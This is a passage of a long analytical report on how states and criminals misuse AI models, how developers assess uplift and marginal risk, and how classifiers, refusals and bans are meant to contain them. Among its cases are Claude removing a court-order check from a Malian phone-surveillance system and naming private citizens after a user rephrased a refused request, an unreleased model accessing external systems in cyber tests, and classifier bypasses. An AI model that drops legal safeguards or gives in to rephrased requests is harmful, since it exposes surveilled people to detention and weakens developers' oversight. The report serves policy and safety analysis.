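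The change ties the planning program to a real dispute, a link that would be harder to claim if the researcher had kept to an invented map. But the scenario doesn't mean that anyone has decided to attack. Military researchers in many countries model wars that their governments may never fight, and Anthropic doesn't say that anyone outside the project used the software.

### Proposals and purchasing

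The anti-torpedo proposal came with a briefing for executives, a comparison with American systems drawn from public sources, and a specification that the user hoped a Chinese defence manufacturer would approve. The user had Claude play a hostile expert and criticise each draft of the proposal, then revised the text. Anthropic thinks this sped up a review that people would normally carry out.

A proposal like this is persuasive writing, but its readers differ from those of a covert influence campaign. Most such campaigns fail because nobody reads the articles, whereas a procurement office has to read what bidders send it, and its engineers are better able to spot a weak argument. The user claimed to be an equipment maker in the US defence sector, but Anthropic doesn't know which company the user worked with and doesn't report whether the manufacturer approved the specification.

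The Moscow purchaser wanted German magnetometers (instruments that measure magnetic fields), several thousand space-grade solar wafers, and oxygen systems for aircrew. Claude helped find intermediaries in mainland China and Hong Kong and wrote requests for quotes in three languages. The requests concealed who the goods were for. In briefings for a director, the purchaser openly described the aim as avoiding European trade controls.

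Some of the purchaser's work was less suspicious, including a contract to build a hospital for a Russian National Guard unit. The purchaser also said the magnetometers were for civilian biomedical work. For some orders, Anthropic could not confirm that the customer belonged to the government or the defence industry. It also doesn't say whether any restricted goods arrived.

This case resembles the earlier example of a supplier who has a tender translated, but here the model did much of the work of a purchasing office. It collected prices and supplier links for about 40 items per tender and merged the results into the purchaser's records. A clerk and a translator could have done the same, so the model probably added little to any single purchase, but it let one person handle many at once. Anthropic doesn't describe the model haggling over prices, so the case is not evidence about bargaining.

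### Espionage

The results of espionage are easier to establish, because investigators can often see what the spies took. The suspected Russian group targeted more than 20 organisations, including ministries, embassies, think tanks and defence companies, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. It copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components. It also stole the development kit for a drone's vision system and spent several days working out how the product was built. The group took more than 300,000 national identity records from a technology authority in North Africa.

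The group used AI at every stage. Agents rebuilt its malicious software when security products began to recognise it, and people stepped in mainly to adjust the process. Anthropic concludes that capable attackers can now, "at least in theory", get round a new defence faster than defenders can produce one. It doesn't give figures for how long the group kept its access compared with earlier campaigns.

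Attribution is firmer here than in most of the other cases, though not certain. Anthropic says its findings are consistent with public reporting that links the operators to Midnight Blizzard, a group that Western governments connect to Russia's foreign intelligence service. In *Anthropic disrupts bioweapons research efforts, Russian hacking, Chinese Claude misuse*, Vicens and Baptista (2026) call the campaign "suspected Russia-linked".

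This way of working was already well known from a hacking campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025, though critics disputed how automated the campaign was. Anthropic linked it to China and suspected state sponsorship. By September 2026, the company was reporting that every class of threat actor it investigated had adopted the same approach. This suggests that the approach is practical, but it doesn't settle the dispute over automation, since both reports come from the same company.

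Another Chinese-speaking group shows how hard it can be to tell state hackers from private ones. Anthropic thinks the group's members live in Changsha, and two of them were undergraduates. One was interviewing for a job in offensive operations at a Chinese security company. The group targeted about 50 organisations, including several governments, and kept AI agents running to collect public American military documents.

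Anthropic calls this espionage, and the documents match the interests of Chinese intelligence. But the group carried out hands-on break-ins only against victims inside China, which would be odd for a foreign intelligence service. Students building a reputation, contractors gathering samples to sell or a unit in training could have left similar traces.

The Iran-linked naval study used public information rather than stolen data. The user had Claude gather the names of US personnel from captions on military photographs, public identifiers for ships and aircraft, and a list of websites that exposed naval movements. This information is far more useful in one handbook than scattered across the internet. The user also had Claude list known security flaws in shipboard equipment. Anthropic doesn't report an attack that relied on the handbooks.

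### Surveillance and recruitment

Claude's work was clearly put to use in Mali. One subscriber, probably an independent consultant in Bamako, used Claude to do most of the engineering for a system that monitors all three of the country's mobile networks. The system can collect call records, texts and voice traffic, recognise people by voice when they change SIM cards, and flag those who use encryption.

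The system also writes an intelligence dossier on any phone number. Malian law requires a court order before anyone discloses certain records, but the consultant had the model remove the check for one from the part of the system that produces dossiers. The US State Department and Human Rights Watch have documented Malian security services detaining and abducting journalists and opposition figures, so people in the files face a real risk.

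Claude built this system, but a different model, running on local equipment, produces the dossiers. Anthropic's ban on the consultant ended Claude's help with the design but didn't stop the surveillance.

A China-linked operation in Syria relied more on persuasion. It targeted Uyghur armed units that had joined the new Syrian army. The user tried to recruit people who might have access to those units, sometimes by offering money. Claude turned messages from more than 100 WhatsApp groups into profiles that noted debts, separation from family and relatives still in Xinjiang. It then drafted messages in Syrian Arabic, translated replies as they arrived and acted as an expert checking whether the approach was convincing.

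Of the state cases, this one comes closest to a capability bundle, because the user, who spoke no Arabic, relied on the profile to decide what to offer and on the translation to offer it. Claude declined several of the most serious requests, including covert interrogation. Anthropic believes, with low confidence, that the user was a contractor for Chinese state security. It doesn't say whether anyone in Syria agreed to inform.

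### Labour, skill and the comparison with crime

Most of these users gained labour and speed more than new skill. Anthropic says the people in its four weapons-software cases already had access to the hardware they were writing for and expertise in it. Russian intelligence could run phishing campaigns long before it had language models. In China, a unit that collects intelligence on religious groups once had many teams of analysts and is now a single office that uses an AI assistant to produce thousands of investigations a month.

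The record of criminal use is similar in this respect, and there are exceptions in both criminal and state use. The North Koreans in remote jobs apparently couldn't have done the work without a model, and the recruiter in Syria couldn't have written a convincing message without one. Mali's intelligence service may not have had the engineers to build a national monitoring system, although it could perhaps have bought one from a surveillance company. The assumption that states already employ specialists fits Russia and China better than it fits poorer governments and armed movements.

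Anthropic claims that AI has closed the gap between states and individuals. This is plausible for breaking into networks, where the company's criminal and state cases look much alike. It is much less convincing for weapons, because a gang with an AI subscription still lacks a rocket, a test range and a navy to sell to.

Bans also seem to hinder state-linked users less. The Yemeni team had already built simulation tools that worked offline without Claude. The Chinese air-defence researcher had connected the planning program to a model on an internal network, and the Malian system never depended on Claude to run. Losing the account would still have slowed all three projects.

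One company, Anthropic, selected all of this evidence. Three of its six weapons and procurement cases were in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. Anthropic's rules on supported regions exclude users in China and Russia, so accounts there may attract scrutiny sooner than a weapons maker's account in a permitted country.

### Open use by the US military

Who counts as an adversary depends on the speaker. To a Chinese shipbuilder, the anti-torpedo proposal is a normal bid for a defence contract, and American contractors write similar documents for their own navy. But Anthropic's list of misuse extends beyond America's rivals to include a surveillance vendor that appears to be Israeli and Singaporean, and an influence operation for officials of the United Arab Emirates.

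The US Department of Defense (the Pentagon) uses the same companies' models openly. In July 2025 it made agreements with Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI to develop AI for national security work (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). Biddle (2026), in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, describes close cooperation with all four, based on records that The Intercept sued to obtain.

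Most of the use is probably office work. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal AI service, had almost 1.7 million users by July 2026 (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*). At the end of August the Pentagon added ChatGPT and xAI's Grok to the service, which already offered Google's Gemini (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026, *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*) reports that 3 million people can now use them.

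Not everyone with this access has the most capable tools. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, quotes an official who could use a personal Claude subscription at home to do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. The official could not build agents on GenAI.mil or connect it to an inbox. A lone consultant in Bamako may therefore have had a more useful assistant than many American officers.

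The US military has also used these models in combat operations. Court filings made public in June 2026 showed that a government version of Grok had run inside the Maven Smart System during the war with Iran. Commanders use Maven to combine intelligence and select targets. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said Maven had supported the use of more than 2,000 munitions against 2,000 targets in 96 hours. Those figures cover Maven as a whole and don't show how much Grok contributed.

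### The dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic's models were the first of their kind on the Pentagon's classified networks, according to Toh and Mullins (2026) in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*. The company wanted its contract to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon insisted on being able to use the software for "all lawful purposes", and in February 2026 it designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Croxton (2026) notes in *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'* that the label more often goes to companies with suspected ties to adversarial governments.

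The Pentagon had relied on two separate laws to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, so the company sued in two courts. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that a judge in San Francisco found one designation unlawful in August. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Stanciuc's *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (2026) reports that the court found "ample support" for it.

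Anthropic published its account of Chinese, Russian and Iranian misuse on 10 September, while waiting for the Washington ruling. The pending ruling gave the company an additional motive to show how useful it could be to national security, but this is no reason to think the reported cases are false.

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said that month that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other companies' models and that Maven users much preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude. Toh and Mullins, however, wrote in late October that it was still unclear whether the Pentagon had found an adequate replacement, and cited media reports that it was struggling to remove Claude from critical systems.

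Michael does want AI companies to restrict some users. In June he called the weaponisation of models concerning and said developers had a responsibility to protect their models from exploitation (Stassis, 2026, *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation*). His position is consistent if the government decides which military uses are legitimate and companies enforce that decision against everyone else. Anthropic held that a supplier may refuse certain uses even when its own government considers them lawful.

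### The argument of *Mind the Gap*

Armed forces' current uses of AI include surveillance, intelligence analysis and finding targets. In *Mind the Gap*, Khlaaf, West and Whittaker (2024) argue that the policy debate has concentrated on the wrong military danger by focusing mostly on whether models could help someone build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. That concern led to rules for models trained with more than a certain amount of computation and to proposals for keeping model weights secret, neither of which addresses the current military uses.

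Their argument centres on personal data. Developers train commercial models on enormous amounts of material about ordinary people, some of it scraped from the web and some bought from data brokers. This data also has intelligence value, so a model trained on it can connect people's commercial and online activity to a military target list. Keeping the model's weights secret doesn't protect the data, because attackers can recover some of it just by studying the model's answers. For the same reason, a ban on exporting personal data achieves little unless it also covers models trained on that data.

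Khlaaf and colleagues point to Gaza, where the Israeli military has used AI systems called Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy. They write that these systems made error-prone predictions from personal data and facilitated a significant civilian death toll. They acknowledge that none of the three is a general-purpose model, so Gaza is a warning about how armies use such predictions but not direct evidence about chatbots.

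Khlaaf and colleagues also think commercial models make military systems easier to attack. Nobody can trace all the web pages and human ratings that shaped a model, and an enemy could have planted some of them. They recommend treating personal data in training sets as a security risk and requiring developers of military AI to document the origin of everything used to build it. They also want governments to assess whether armed forces could build their own models without commercial ones, though they doubt this would solve every problem.

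The 2026 record supports their point about priorities. Mali's phone system is in use, and American commanders select targets with software that includes commercial models. Anthropic does describe five cases of research that could support biological weapons, but says they are not evidence of an imminent threat from its model.

The record gives less support to their explanation of how personal data reaches the military. In Mali, Syria and the Iranian naval study, the users supplied the data themselves or had the model collect it. They needed a model that could read, write code and draw inferences, and removing personal details from its training data would have done little to stop them.

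There is also a case for the attention biological weapons receive. A successful attack with an engineered virus could kill far more people than a badly chosen air strike, so even a small chance of one may justify a lot of effort to prevent it. This doesn't justify ignoring surveillance, which is harming people now, and a government could work on both.

Michael defends military use on the grounds that troops would be at a disadvantage without the best available models. He has also argued that one private company cannot set the US military's rules. The misuse cases give the first claim some support, because people working on Chinese and Russian weapons already use American models without permission. The second claim is about democratic control. It would also cover Mali's government, which decides for itself how to use the technology, but it is stronger where courts and legislatures actually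 check what "lawful" covers.

Neither claim resolves the security objection. An army that needs AI may still be unwise to get it from products trained on the open web. The Pentagon now uses several suppliers, which protects it if one falls behind or refuses a task. This protects it much less against planted training data, because all of these companies rely heavily on the same internet data.

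## How the risk is assessed

To judge how much a model adds to the danger, an assessor has to estimate what its users would have achieved without it. The missile team in Yemen already had rockets, and Mali's intelligence service could perhaps have bought its phone-monitoring system from a surveillance company. Developers and governments then have to decide how much added danger calls for stronger safeguards.

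### Uplift, capability and marginal risk

Uplift always refers to a particular actor attempting a particular task:

uplift = chance of success with the model − chance of success without it

Uplift is the difference between what an actor can do with a model and what they could do with the best alternative they could realistically use, such as a search engine, a hired specialist or another model. A single model therefore has a separate uplift figure for each combination of actor and task.

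Capability is what the model itself can do. A model that finds nine of the ten flaws a tester has planted in a program is highly capable. A student with no scanner might gain a lot from it, but a security firm whose scanner already finds the same nine would gain nothing.

The total marginal risk from everyone who might misuse a model depends on uplift, how many people try, how much damage each success does and how well the victims can defend themselves. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, argued for judging open-weight models by their marginal risk. They concluded that research at the time could not show how much risk such models added to that of existing technology.

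The choice of baseline can change the assessed risk. Suppose novices succeed at some task 5% of the time without AI, and three successive models raise the figure to 8%, 11% and 15%. An assessor who compares each model with the one before it will find gains of only three or four percentage points, but the third model's gain over the 5% baseline is ten points. The first comparison is useful for deciding whether to release the latest model, and the second for deciding how much society should spend on defence.

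### Novices and experts in an invented example

Suppose 1,000 novices and 10 experts each attempt the same kind of crime once, with help from an AI model that triples the novices' chance of success but raises the experts' chance only slightly.

| | 1,000 novices | 10 experts |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success without the model | 5% | 60% |
| Chance of success with the model | 15% | 65% |
| Uplift | 10 points | 5 points |
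| Extra successes | 100 | 0.5 |
| Harm from each success | $10,000 | $5 million |
| Extra harm | $1 million | $2.5 million |

Novices account for 200 times as many extra crimes as experts. But experts may choose bigger targets and do more damage. If each expert success does more than 200 times as much harm as a novice success, as it does here, experts account for more of the added harm. An assessor who looks only at novices, or only at success rates, could therefore miss most of the added harm.

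The model can also change the number of attempts. If it persuades another 500 novices that the crime is worth trying, 1,500 people try it and 15% succeed, which makes 225 successes instead of the original 50. The increase is 175, although the uplift for each person is still ten percentage points.

A model can also make each success more harmful. The experts expect 6 successes without the model and 6.5 with it. If the model also raises the harm from each success from $5 million to $6 million, the expected total harm rises from $30 million to $39 million. Most of that increase comes from crimes that would have succeeded anyway. FulcrumSec apparently used AI to find the most valuable parts of a victim's data, which could raise the harm from each success in this way. A test of whether a model can break into a network would not detect that effect.

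### Capability tests and expert judgement

Capability tests are the cheapest way to assess risk, but they measure real harm least directly. The U.S. AI Safety Institute recommends using them first, to identify models that lack a dangerous ability, then running slower, more precise tests if the results are worrying or unclear. Capability tests can rule out an ability only if the testers try hard to draw it out, by adjusting the model's instructions, giving it better software or training it further. If a threat actor could put in more effort than the testers did, the institute advises the testers to allow for the difference.

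The institute recommends that any substitute task used to test safeguards be at least as easy as the real crime. If a skilled team can't make the model do the easier task, a criminal probably can't make it do the harder one. The institute also suggests testing a model without safeguards, with them, and inside a finished product. The British tests on the Zero Energy network, for instance, ran with OpenAI's safeguards off, so they measured what the models could do, not what an ordinary customer could get them to do.

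Some tests that researchers describe as measuring uplift measure the model's capability instead. Liu and colleagues distinguish "uplift", where a model helps a person attack a network, from "autonomy", where the model carries out the whole attack. They use hacking exercises to estimate uplift and more realistic simulated attacks to estimate autonomy. But AI agents complete the hacking exercises without human participants, and there is no comparison group. The scores suggest which skills a model could provide to a person, but they don't measure how much better anyone would do with its help.

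Expert judgement can account for factors that a capability test leaves out, such as whether a group wants to commit a crime and can get the materials for it. Experts can also consider cases that would be too dangerous to test. However, knowledge about chemical and biological weapons is closely guarded, so a developer may struggle to find anyone qualified. Experts may also disagree widely, and it can take years to find out who was right. The U.S. AI Safety Institute suggests keeping a record of earlier predictions and comparing them with what happened after similar models came out.

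### Trials with and without the model

A controlled trial estimates uplift directly, as the difference between the success rates of people working with and without the model. Researchers assign participants to the two groups at random, because people who choose to use a model may already be more skilled or more determined.

The persuasion trials described earlier come close to this, but they mostly compare a model with a human persuader, which shows what would happen if the model replaced the person. To measure how much a model helps a fraudster who already writes well, researchers would have to compare fraudsters, or realistic stand-ins, working with and without it.

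Small trials can easily miss a real effect. If researchers tested the novices in the example with 50 people in each group, they would expect two or three successes without the model and seven or eight with it. Even if the measured difference were exactly ten percentage points, the usual 95% margin of error would be about 12 points, so the result would be compatible with no uplift. They would need about 140 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a true ten-point difference.

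Experts are much harder to study because detecting their five-point gain with the same reliability would take nearly 1,500 people in each group, and in the example only ten experts exist worldwide. For rare skills, assessors therefore have to rely on capability tests and judgement, even though expert users may account for most of the added harm.

The American standards agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is now working on guidance for such studies. On 24 November it published a draft for comment, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), and will accept responses until 22 February. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", which President Trump ordered federal agencies in September to use in place of "artificial intelligence", according to Dickey, in *AI by any other name?*

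### Observed misuse and quantitative models

Observed cases of misuse involve real offenders, but they don't show what those offenders would have done without the model. Even if a provider could count 150 successes among the 1,000 novices in the example, it wouldn't know whether the model had caused 100 of them or none.

Guru and colleagues' study of banned accounts helps track what offenders ask for, but it had no comparable group of offenders without access to Claude. Hughes and colleagues' study of criminal forums partly fills this gap because it includes people who tried AI and found it unhelpful. It also covers the years before such models existed, though much else about cybercrime changed over that time.

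A quantitative risk model, such as the one Murray and colleagues built for cyberattacks, combines the other kinds of evidence into an estimate of total harm. Readers can see and change each assumption, but errors can build up. Murray and colleagues multiplied four main quantities, from the number of attackers to the harm per success. If each estimate were double the true value, the final figure would be 16 times too high. Errors in opposite directions would partly cancel out, but assessors can't rely on this, because experts who overrate AI at one step may well overrate it at the others. The result can therefore look more precise than the underlying tests and judgements justify.

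### How NIST AI 800-1 organises an assessment

The U.S. AI Safety Institute, which is part of NIST, wrote its draft guidelines, NIST AI 800-1, mainly for the companies that build general-purpose models. The U.S. AI Safety Institute lists seven objectives, some of which continue throughout a model's life:

1. Identify the potential misuse risks.
2. Plan how to manage them.
3. Protect the model from theft, if necessary.
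4. Measure the risk of misuse.
5. Put safeguards in place before release.
6. Monitor for misuse and respond to it.
7. Disclose how the company manages the risk.

Risk assessment begins before training, when the developer forecasts the new model's abilities from those of similar models already in use. The developer then writes "threat profiles". Each profile describes a threat actor, the chain of tasks the actor would have to complete, how the model could help with each task, and the harm that would follow. For a ransomware gang, the chain would include breaking in, reading the stolen files, negotiating the ransom and collecting it. The same ability can appear in several profiles, since a gang and a state might use it differently.

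The developer then estimates how likely and how severe each harm would be, taking into account the tools the actor already has and barriers such as controls on physical materials. It also decides in advance which safeguards each ability would require. The institute advises a developer whose plan depends on keeping the model secret to adjust or halt development when the risk of theft rises, until it has the risk under control.

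The measurements come later, so the developer can compare them with its forecasts. This order makes it harder for a company to decide after a bad result that it was acceptable all along. But under the draft, companies would weigh risks against their own tolerance rather than a common limit, so two of them could follow the same steps, get the same scores and make opposite decisions. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025) put risk thresholds first among its five proposed changes.

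The guidelines have long remained a draft. The first version came out in the summer of 2024 and the second in January 2025, with comments open until 15 March, according to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk* lists their status since then as "processing consultation".

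NIST has meanwhile moved on to narrower documents about measurement. Its draft on automated tests, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, was open for comment until the end of March 2026, and another paper in the series covers NIST's approach to the statistics of testing. NIST's AI Safety Institute has become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. On 8 November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. The draft on uplift appeared about two weeks later.

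### Thresholds that trigger safeguards

A capability threshold sets in advance which safeguards a developer must have if an assessment shows that its model can do a certain thing. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated frameworks for managing such risks in 2025. Most of these commitments are voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to turn some into law.

OpenAI's framework has changed the most in what it covers. The first version, from late 2023, graded models from "low" to "critical" in four areas: cybersecurity, persuasion, the model's autonomy, and chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats. The second version, from April 2025, tracks cybersecurity, biological and chemical weapons, and AI that improves itself. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* also lists areas for further research, including nuclear and radiological risks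 and models that deliberately underperform in tests.

The second version removed persuasion from the framework, so a high persuasion score would no longer trigger the framework's safeguards. OpenAI said it would instead handle persuasion through its rules for how models behave, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. Fortune (2025) reported that some critics objected. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told the magazine that he welcomed the update overall, but he complained that it no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models, which are models given extra training for a particular purpose. This matters for persuasion too, because extra training made a small model about as persuasive as a much larger one in the trials by Hackenburg and colleagues.

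The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, names four risks: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI uses the same categories in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with the code and with California law. It therefore assesses manipulation for regulators, although it doesn't track persuasion in its main framework.

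Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* has covered cyber abilities since its first version in May 2024, and the company added harmful manipulation in September 2025. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, where Liu and colleagues work, covers both in its framework, which is a programme of risk tests. NIST AI 800-1 is general guidance, so only the first two rows of the table describe developers' commitments about their own products.

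| Framework | Hacking | Persuasion or manipulation | Conventional weapons | Negotiation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Since late 2023 | Late 2023 to April 2025 | Not a tracked category | Not a tracked category |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework | Since May 2024 | Since September 2025 | Not in the September 2025 version | Not in the September 2025 version |
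| EU code of practice | Since July 2025 | Since July 2025 | Not a named risk | Not a named risk |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Since 2025 | Since 2025 | Not covered | Not covered |
| NIST AI 800-1 (draft) | Since 2024 | Not among its main examples | Not among its main examples | Not among its main examples |

Anthropic introduced its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (RSP) in September 2023. The first version matched levels of ability with required safeguards and committed the company to pause if it could not put them in place in time, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI. A past version of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed Anthropic to release a model if it was far enough below the next threshold, or if it had passed the threshold and the company had added the stronger safeguards and checked that they were sufficient.

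In October 2024, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* listed cyber operations as an ability that needed investigation but did not set a threshold for them. Anthropic left persuasion out of its commitments because it thought the ability was not well enough understood. It has since revised the policy seven times, most substantially in version 3.0, released in February 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). Version 3.4 (*Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2026), in effect from July, has sections on regular risk reports and outside review of them. Anthropic's tests of drone software and intelligence targeting in September 2026 show that a developer can measure military abilities, but a test score doesn't automatically trigger any action unless someone sets a threshold for it.

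### Deciding when the tests are inconclusive

Developers often have to act before they know whether a model has passed a threshold. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models with additional safeguards in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. If the companies had required proof of danger first, they would have released the models without those safeguards. But the "cannot rule out" standard is easy to meet when the tests are weak. In the invented trial with 50 novices per group, researchers could rule out neither zero uplift nor an uplift of 20 points.

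OpenAI applied the same standard to hacking in August. Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out "Critical" cyber abilities in its Astra model, a conclusion it had reached the night before based on tests and expert assessments. The British results on the Zero Energy network in December suggest that the caution was reasonable.

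The case also exposed a weakness in planning. When the second version of the framework came out, the forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* noted that OpenAI had not yet specified what it would do if a model reached the Critical level. Sixteen months later, a model might have reached it. On 18 August, the company said it had paused its largest planned run of one kind of training while it strengthened safeguards and prepared another version of the framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). An unreleased model had also accessed external systems during internal cyber tests.

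### One domain at a time

These frameworks mostly score each danger separately. A model could therefore fall below the thresholds for both hacking and manipulation, yet be good enough at each to run a scheme that needs both. In the three-step example, improving every step had a far larger effect than the separate gains suggested.

The problem is probably smaller when hacking is the hardest part of a crime. A model good enough to transform ransomware would probably reach a cyber threshold, and the resulting safeguards would protect against the whole scheme, including the ransom notes. Abilities also tend to improve together, so a model that is excellent at bargaining and persuasion probably has some coding ability.

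Capability tests give less warning of schemes in which no single ability would count as a severe danger. Neither the user who tried to recruit informants in Syria nor the studio behind the dating apps needed a model that could break into a well-defended company or design a weapon. Anthropic could ban the accounts, but a score on a hacking or weapons test would have given little warning of either case.

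There are still good reasons to assess the domains separately. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that OpenAI tracks a danger only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and immediate or irreversible. A vague fear that several abilities might combine badly would not count as measurable. Testers can repeat a hacking exercise on each new model and see whether the score has risen, but there is no agreed test for hacking, bargaining and translation used together.

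Separate categories also make it clearer what to do about a bad result. A developer can respond to a high score in biology by adding a classifier for biology questions, and to a high score in hacking by giving security professionals vetted access. If a combined score rose, the developer would still have to find out which ability was responsible to know what to restrict. There are also too many combinations to test one by one, since the nine dangerous capabilities that Shevlane and colleagues listed in 2023 can form 502 groups of two or more.

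An assessor does not need to test every combination of abilities, because most would not serve any criminal purpose. The threat profiles in NIST AI 800-1 start from a harmful project and list its tasks, so a single profile can include several abilities. This is the closest that official guidance comes to assessing abilities jointly. The U.S. AI Safety Institute warns that harm often results from a chain of tasks, and that a model may help with only some of them. The document's appendices, however, cover misuse domains separately, with one on chemical and biological misuse and another on cyber misuse.

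Other ways of considering abilities together include Shevlane and colleagues' rule of thumb about a model's whole profile and Murray and colleagues' step-by-step risk models. The Shanghai AI Laboratory's original framework includes a category called collusion, in which several AI agents work together to obtain money or sensitive information through impersonation and other deception. Liu and colleagues did not update that category in their February 2026 assessment.

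In its *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), the think tank Center for Data Innovation asked the institute to address systems of several agents, where misuse can spread from one agent to the next. The dating studio combined models from several companies, so even a thorough assessment of one model would have covered only part of its system.

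## What the companies that run the models can control

Before release, a developer has to imagine who might misuse its model. Once the model is on sale, the company running it can see the actual requests, but it usually can't see what they are for. In many cases of misuse, the purpose is what makes a request harmful.

### Ordinary requests with a hidden purpose

The Moscow purchaser's requests to Claude were much like an honest purchasing manager's. Anthropic says this kind of misuse is particularly hard to catch because the requests seem "individually mundane". The purchaser's briefings to a director revealed the purpose, but a filter that checked each email separately would not have linked the emails to that purpose.

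In biology, even a complete project can be ambiguous. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) points out that making a live vaccine means growing the pathogen it protects against, and that the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic components of snake venom. Someone with a harmful aim can therefore present their work as medical research. Users may also not know what their work is for. Most of the thousands of researchers in Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, believed they were doing basic or defensive work, and would have honestly given the wrong answer if a company had asked about their intentions.

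People who expect a company to monitor them divide their work among several providers, so each company may see only part of a project.

Companies therefore combine several controls, which rely on different information.

| Control | What the company has to go on | What can still get past |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal by the model | The current conversation | A harmful project made of harmless-looking tasks |
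| Classifier | Each request and answer | A harmful purpose behind permitted content |
| Account monitoring | Patterns over weeks and across accounts | Work done with other providers or offline |
| Identity and location checks | Documents, payment details and connections | False or stolen identities |
| Bans | Accounts it can link to one operator | New accounts, and software the operator has already finished |
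| Warnings from others | What another company or investigator noticed | Misuse that nobody has noticed |
| Vetted access | An organisation's identity and stated purpose | A trusted user who is dishonest or gets hacked |

### Refusals and filters

Refusals work best when a request is openly harmful. Claude refused nine out of ten plainly malicious requests from an Iranian user who was building spying software, but Anthropic says its safeguards worked less consistently on the rest of the project. In the Central African Republic, Claude wrote propaganda for the Russian operator but refused his request to name real people as militants, which was meant to get the security forces to act against them.

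Users also sometimes got past a refusal by persisting. Claude refused to write a weekly report on unrest for a user linked to China's security services. The user asked again in a different way, and Claude named ten private citizens for the authorities to control. In a related case, Claude complied over many sessions and no safeguard stopped it.

Classifiers check every request to Fable, the version of Anthropic's most capable model that is on general sale. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately sets them to block some requests that are probably harmless. With this "safety margin", a request has to look clearly safe to get through, so the classifiers are less likely to miss a dangerous one. Someone who tricks them slightly may get answers only to the probably harmless requests in the margin. Anthropic gave Fable 5 a wider margin than it gave any earlier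 model.

Even an accurate classifier flags mostly innocent people when harmful requests are rare. Suppose 100 requests in every million are harmful, and a classifier catches 99% of them but also flags 1% of the harmless ones. It will flag 99 harmful requests and about 10,000 harmless ones, so only about one flagged request in 100 is harmful. A company that banned everyone it flagged would lose many honest customers. When Fable 5's classifiers flag a request about hacking, biology or chemistry, the system usually passes it to a less capable model and tells the user.

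Filters can also fail. At the launch in June, Anthropic said outside testers had spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal bypass, a single method that would unlock a whole class of harmful behaviour, without finding one. Britain's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to rule out such bypasses, and aims to make them slow and expensive enough that it can detect them before anyone uses them widely.

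Within days of the launch, the US government learned that Amazon researchers had found a narrower bypass, which got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless coding requests. Anthropic also found that much weaker models could identify the same flaws. If so, the bypass added little risk, and the new classifier inconvenienced programmers without making attacks much harder. Anthropic has an interest in playing down a failure of its safeguards, although it says government testers agreed that the safeguards were extremely strong.

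Anthropic is drafting a common scale for the severity of bypasses with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Bypasses would be scored on how much they add to what other tools offer, how many kinds of attack they help with, how much effort they take to use and how easily people can find them. The June bypass would score low on the first criterion if Anthropic's tests are right.

Filters for weapons are more recent. After finding people using Claude to write software for rockets and attack drones, Anthropic added classifiers for weapons development and high-yield explosives. It says the classifiers "will be imperfect" because the underlying engineering is dual-use, but it thinks an imperfect filter it can improve is better than none.

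### What the biology cases say about filters

Five biology cases that Anthropic published in September 2026 show what a filter can and can't do. The people involved were working scientists, and Anthropic doesn't claim they intended harm.

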